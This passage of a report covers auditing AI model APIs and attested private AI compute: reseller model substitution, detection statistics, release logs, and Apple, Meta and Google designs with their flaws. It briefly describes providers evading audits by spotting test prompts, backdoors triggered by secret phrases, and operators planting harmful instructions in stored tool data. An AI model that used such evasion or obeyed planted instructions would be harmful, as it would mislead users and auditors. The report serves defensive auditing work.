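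Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, and found that 187 research papers had used them. Of 24 endpoints examined at three of these services, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The three services were not a random sample, and the researchers warn that an endpoint that passes once may switch models later.

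A provider can also save money by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, searches for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, after adjusting for harmless differences in settings. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. For each of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model, it raised a false alarm in at most 7% of simulated audits. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to tolerate the same differences, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. API-TAIL failed completely in one experiment, where the substitute was an older release from the same model family. It also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights.

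### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and an update alters 2% of its answers. A user who saved the answers to 150 varied prompts sends the prompts again after the update. The chance that none of the answers changed is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the user has about a 95% chance of detecting the update.

Real models are less repeatable. Even when a user turns random sampling off, an answer can depend on the other requests the server is processing at the same time, and repeated requests may reach different hardware. Suppose 10% of answers differ from one day to the next when nothing has changed. The user should then expect 15 differences among 150 prompts without the update and about 18 with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of three. To detect the update 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the user would need about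 3,200 prompts.

A rare change is hard to detect even without this noise. If an update alters one answer in 10,000, a test of 150 prompts has only a 1.5% chance of revealing it. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, however many are sent, and a change that affects a single customer won't show up in other customers' tests.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A stream of requests consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot, but prompts taken from a customer's normal work and sent from their usual account are harder to single out. Providers can also make testing more expensive, whatever their motive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1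 models reached through OpenRouter, which ended one-token checks there.

A test that detects a change doesn't show whether the new answers are worse. The GPT-4o update changed the model's tone so widely that comparing answers from before and after would probably have revealed the change. OpenAI knew the model had changed but released it because its tests did not measure what had gone wrong.

### What a log of releases could add

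Whenever a provider changed a model, it could publish a transparency log entry with the model's name, the date, a hash of the weights, the system prompt or its hash, and the version of the serving software. For GPT-4o, the log would have shown new weights on April 24, a new system prompt on April 27 and the return of the old weights on April 28. Someone who found ChatGPT oddly flattering on April 26 could have learned that OpenAI had replaced the model two days earlier. The log could also hold announcements of retirements and redirects, which companies now publish on pages they can edit.

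The hashes would be more useful if the provider kept the old weights, as Anthropic says it will for as long as the company exists. An auditor with access to the stored files could check that they match the logged hash, then run a customer's saved prompts on them to test whether the answers the customer received plausibly came from that release.

The log would have been much less useful for Anthropic's faults, because it would list what the company meant to run, and the requests went to the wrong servers by mistake.

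The customer also can't connect an answer with a log entry. Facchini recommends that every response include the version of the model that produced it, which would help customers of an honest provider notice a redirect. But the provider writes that label, and a dishonest provider could write any version. The logged hash doesn't help, because the customer has no weights to compare with it. With an open model, a customer can at least run the publisher's signed weights and compare the answers statistically.

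Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Faster methods exist, but like these proofs, they need the provider's cooperation. Unless the provider can show which release produced an answer, through such a proof or through attestation, a log of releases proves only what the provider has announced.

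## A log that devices enforce: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device checks a server's software before sending it any data. A server has to read a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't hide the contents from the company that runs the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, points out that a new version of an ordinary cloud service could begin recording sensitive data and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

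Apple combines a transparency log with remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report of the software it is running. The attestation provides evidence of what a particular server runs, which a log alone cannot. Without the log, the device would receive a hash that no outsider could connect to any software.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the Mail app to summarize a long email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Macs sent this task to PCC but proofread text locally. The device makes the choice in the background, and users have no setting that restricts it to local models. A request that goes to PCC takes this path:

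1. Before a software release can receive requests, Apple enters its measurements, which are hashes of its code, in a public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed and blocks any later additions. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, guards the server's decryption key.
3. The server produces an attestation that ties its public key to the measurements of the software it is running.
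4. The device contacts Apple through a relay that another company operates, which hides the device's internet address. Apple's load balancer, the program that distributes work, offers a small group of servers without knowing who is asking.
5. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and rejects any server whose measurements do not match a release in the log.
6. The device encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it.
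7. One of them decrypts the email, writes the summary and deletes the data.

If an Apple employee started a server with software modified to save emails, the software's measurement would not match any release in the log, and devices would not send the server anything. To receive data, the employee would have to get the modified software into the log, where researchers could find it.

The device's check prevents unlisted software from receiving data. It doesn't block a harmful release that is listed, but only makes it detectable. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when the related device updates come out, whichever is sooner. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for almost three months before an outsider could examine it.

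### What the log covers

Apple's promise covers all the code that runs on a server. The images Apple publishes contain the software that starts the machine, the operating system, the applications and other programs. Researchers can compare these images with the logged measurements.

Model files are less open. The server protects them against alteration the same way it protects its code, but Apple does not list them among the contents of the published images, and its research tools use demonstration models. Dittmar and colleagues had to repeat some of their earlier requests to test whether the production model had changed between December 2025 and March 2026. The answers stayed the same, although Apple and Google had announced a new model in January.

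Apple can also change some settings while a server runs, and the server receives files from the cloud, according to a 2026 table of contents of Apple's security guide captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. A measurement taken at startup can't pin a value that changes later. The guide has an appendix on the programs that use these settings, so researchers can at least look up where a change could have an effect.

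| Part of the server | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Operating system and startup software | The published image against the log |
| Application code | The published image against the log |
| Model files | Mainly the model's answers |
| Settings that can change during operation | Which programs use them |

### What researchers can do

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software, run it in a virtual machine, and change it to study the result. Most programs run in the virtual machine exactly as they do on a real server, but Apple adapted the startup process and kernel for it. Apple has also published the source code of some important components, including the program that checks attestations.

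Apple pays for serious flaws:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any privileges through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reading users' requests through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reading users' requests from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a configuration error | $50,000 |

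These payments give researchers an incentive to read the software, an incentive that the people who could have found Fina's certificates never had. But the payments go only to people who find a flaw, so someone who examines ten releases and finds nothing wrong earns nothing.

### Faults found by 2026

The most serious published fault was in darwin-init, a program that prepares a server while it starts. Cyber Security News reports that Sentry's researchers found an error in how it unpacked archives. It chose an unpacking method from a file's first four bytes, and one method did not check the destination paths in the archive. A malicious archive could therefore write files outside its own folder, and those files survived a partial restart later in startup.

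Wondrasek (2026) explains in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* that the attestation did not cover configuration files on the writable part of the disk, so a server with altered files could still have matched the log. Apple paid $150,000 for the report of this flaw, and Wondrasek found no sign that anyone had used it to attack users. MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information, and that release 5E290.3 fixes it.

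Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on users' devices and tested how Apple's servers responded to it. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, but found several weaknesses in the tokens that authorize requests. Each device has a long-lived token and a supply of one-time tokens. The researchers used the same one-time token between two and five times. They also combined tokens from two Macs, a combination that the servers would reject according to Apple's documentation. Another value links each one-time token to the long-lived token, so a server that processes two requests from the same device could match them.

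An experiment showed that the servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. Reading the code alone would have suggested that the check was working. None of these weaknesses let the researchers read anyone's requests. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Researchers also cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source code and compare the hashes, as Source Spotter does for Go. Apple publishes only part of the source, and the compiled programs lack the names that would make them easier to follow. Reviewers have to work mostly from machine code, which takes much longer than reading source.

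### An approved program that keeps a copy

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested what a device can learn from a successful check. They studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to turn an iPhone's raw sensor data into a photograph with proof of its origin. The feature requires the server to see the original pixels.

The researchers built a small simulation with two servers that resized photographs. Both servers' measurements were in the simulated log. The second server also calculated a gradient, the set of adjustments that would train a model on the photograph, and saved part of it. Across 27 photographs, the client accepted both servers and received identical files from them. When the researchers removed the second server from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the check was working.

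The saved gradient contained enough information to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph. In the model's first layer, the gradient for each weight equals the value of its input pixel multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias. If the weight's gradient is 0.06 and the bias's gradient is 0.2, the pixel's value is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. Repeating this for every pixel recovered each image almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of data.

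The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains models on customers' photographs. The simulated log accepted the second program without anyone reading it, which is how such a log works. On a real PCC server, a program that kept gradients would also need a way to get them off the machine. Apple allows only specified records to leave, and each full restart makes stored data unreadable by replacing its encryption key. A reviewer could look for changes to these protections in the published image.

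Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple forbid the photograph program to keep derived data, turn off storage and outgoing connections the program doesn't need, and let independent reviewers check those limits. The limits would make the review much easier, because it is simpler to show that a program can't send data out than to show that it never calculates anything harmful.

### Servers in Google's data centers

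Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and it keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies, so a key stolen from one company would not be enough to fake it.

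The arrangement also adds companies whose chips and internal software could contain a flaw. Apple said it would phase in the service's full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarize messages without revealing the messages to Meta. Meta (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken this protection either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. As with PCC, an outside company's relay hides the user's IP address, and the app checks the server's attestation against a log before sending anything.

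Cloudflare, rather than Meta, keeps the log, according to the *Public Report* (2025) by NCC Group, a security company that Meta hired to review the service. The log also includes hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Outsiders could see from such a log that a company had changed a hidden prompt, as OpenAI did during the GPT-4o rollback, although a hash alone would not reveal the new wording.

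Another security company examined the system in detail. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists more than 20 findings, several of which concern the attestation or the log:

- The attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines. An attacker could therefore try to pass off another genuine machine of the same type, perhaps one in a laboratory where physical attacks are easier.
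- Someone could compromise a protected machine through its environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. As with Apple's darwin-init, harmful input could come from outside the code that reviewers examine.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the software images to check them.
- Log entries did not expire, so an old release with a known flaw could remain acceptable. TUF's expiry dates and version checks protect against this kind of replay.

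Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on users' devices. eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* notes that Google publishes hashes of its software but controls the infrastructure. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor's review and planned to let outsiders verify more later.

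That auditor was also NCC Group. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the firm found three problems with the attestation and a weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses. An attacker could identify users under certain conditions by measuring the timing of messages. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once, which makes it hard to match a message to a person. NCC Group (2025) listed the transparency log among the parts it could not cover completely, so the audit provides weaker evidence about the log than about the rest of the system.

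| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google publishes the hashes |
| Outside check on the log | Researchers can test its consistency | A company other than Meta runs it | An auditor partly reviewed it |
| Main fault found | Attestation missed some configuration files | Attestation accepted machines other than Meta's | Timing could identify some users |

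Apple's account of its design does not mention witnesses, so researchers who checked only the public version of its log could miss a split view. Cloudflare runs Meta's log, so Meta would need Cloudflare's cooperation to create a split view. This arrangement provides some of the protection that witnesses would.

### What users still have to trust

Because Apple makes the secure hardware and certifies its servers' keys, it could in principle defeat the system by certifying a key it had created elsewhere and using that key to sign false reports. An independent observer monitors part of the process for approving new servers, which would make this harder to hide. InfoQ (2025) quotes a similar objection to Google's system, that a hardware maker might share its keys voluntarily or because a government forced it to.

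*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that attackers could also extract the private key used for attestation from AMD processors of the time. A cloud company with that key could fake a report and read data it had promised to protect. Meta's system uses a later version of the same AMD technology, which is one reason the missing link to Meta's own machines matters.

Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it. It also limits what an attacker could gain by breaking into one server. Suppose the service has 10,000 servers and 50 of them can read each request. A compromised server could then decrypt at most 0.5% of requests, and the attacker could not steer a chosen person's requests toward it. But if someone made 600 requests, there would be about a 95% chance that the server could decrypt at least one of them (1 − 0.995^600). The attacker would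 still not know whose request it was unless the text revealed it.

Users also depend on the software that performs the check. Apple writes its devices' operating systems and Meta writes WhatsApp, so either company could release a version that accepts any server. Logging the server software would not expose such a change. Dittmar and colleagues' examination of Apple's devices is therefore valuable, but it covered particular versions, and someone would have to repeat it after later updates.

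Devices accept a new release as soon as it is in the log, even if nobody has downloaded or examined it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of transparency, depending on whether the maker, an outside company or the wider community reviews the system. Apple makes community review possible but does not require it. Ernst & Young audited Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers a year of its process for preparing PCC servers. Such an audit can show that Apple followed its procedures, but it does not replace reading each release.

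### Why ordinary tool servers can't easily do this

The operator of a remote tool server, such as the one that looks up error reports, could in principle offer the same protection. The hardware is becoming easier to rent, and developers can use OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services. Most of the remaining obstacles come from what tool servers do and who connects to them.

PCC doesn't need to keep a user's text after summarizing it, because the summary depends only on that text and the model. An error-report server, however, must store reports so that they can be retrieved later. Its attested program would read them from a database that the operator can edit, so an operator could plant harmful instructions in a report without changing any logged code. Attesting the database software as well would show how it stores records but not whether the records are genuine.

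Many tools also pass data to other companies. A server that sends email through Postmark or searches the web could prove what its own software does, but that proof would not protect the data after it left the server. In Apple's design, servers that share work check one another's attestations on the user's behalf. A tool's operator would have to persuade every company it relies on to support the same checks.

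Hiding the user is harder too, because the error-report server has to know which company's reports to show, while Apple's servers don't need to know who is asking for a summary. An operator who knows the customer can treat that customer differently. A reviewer might notice code that singled out one customer, but the log wouldn't cover an instruction stored in that customer's database record.

Apple controls both the servers and the devices, so it could make the check compulsory from the first day. MCP clients come from many companies, and the protocol has no standard way for a client to ask a server for an attestation. A client that refused every server without one would lose nearly all its tools, and an operator gains little from publishing its software if no client asks for an attestation. Even if clients did ask, a small tool server is unlikely to attract the researchers that Apple attracts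 with bounties, and its operator may release new code every day.

The design better suits tools that keep no data and contact no one else, such as a program that converts documents between formats. The operator could publish the program, log its hash and attest to the server that runs it. A client could then confirm that it was sending a confidential document to the published version, and a reviewer would have a small, self-contained program to read.
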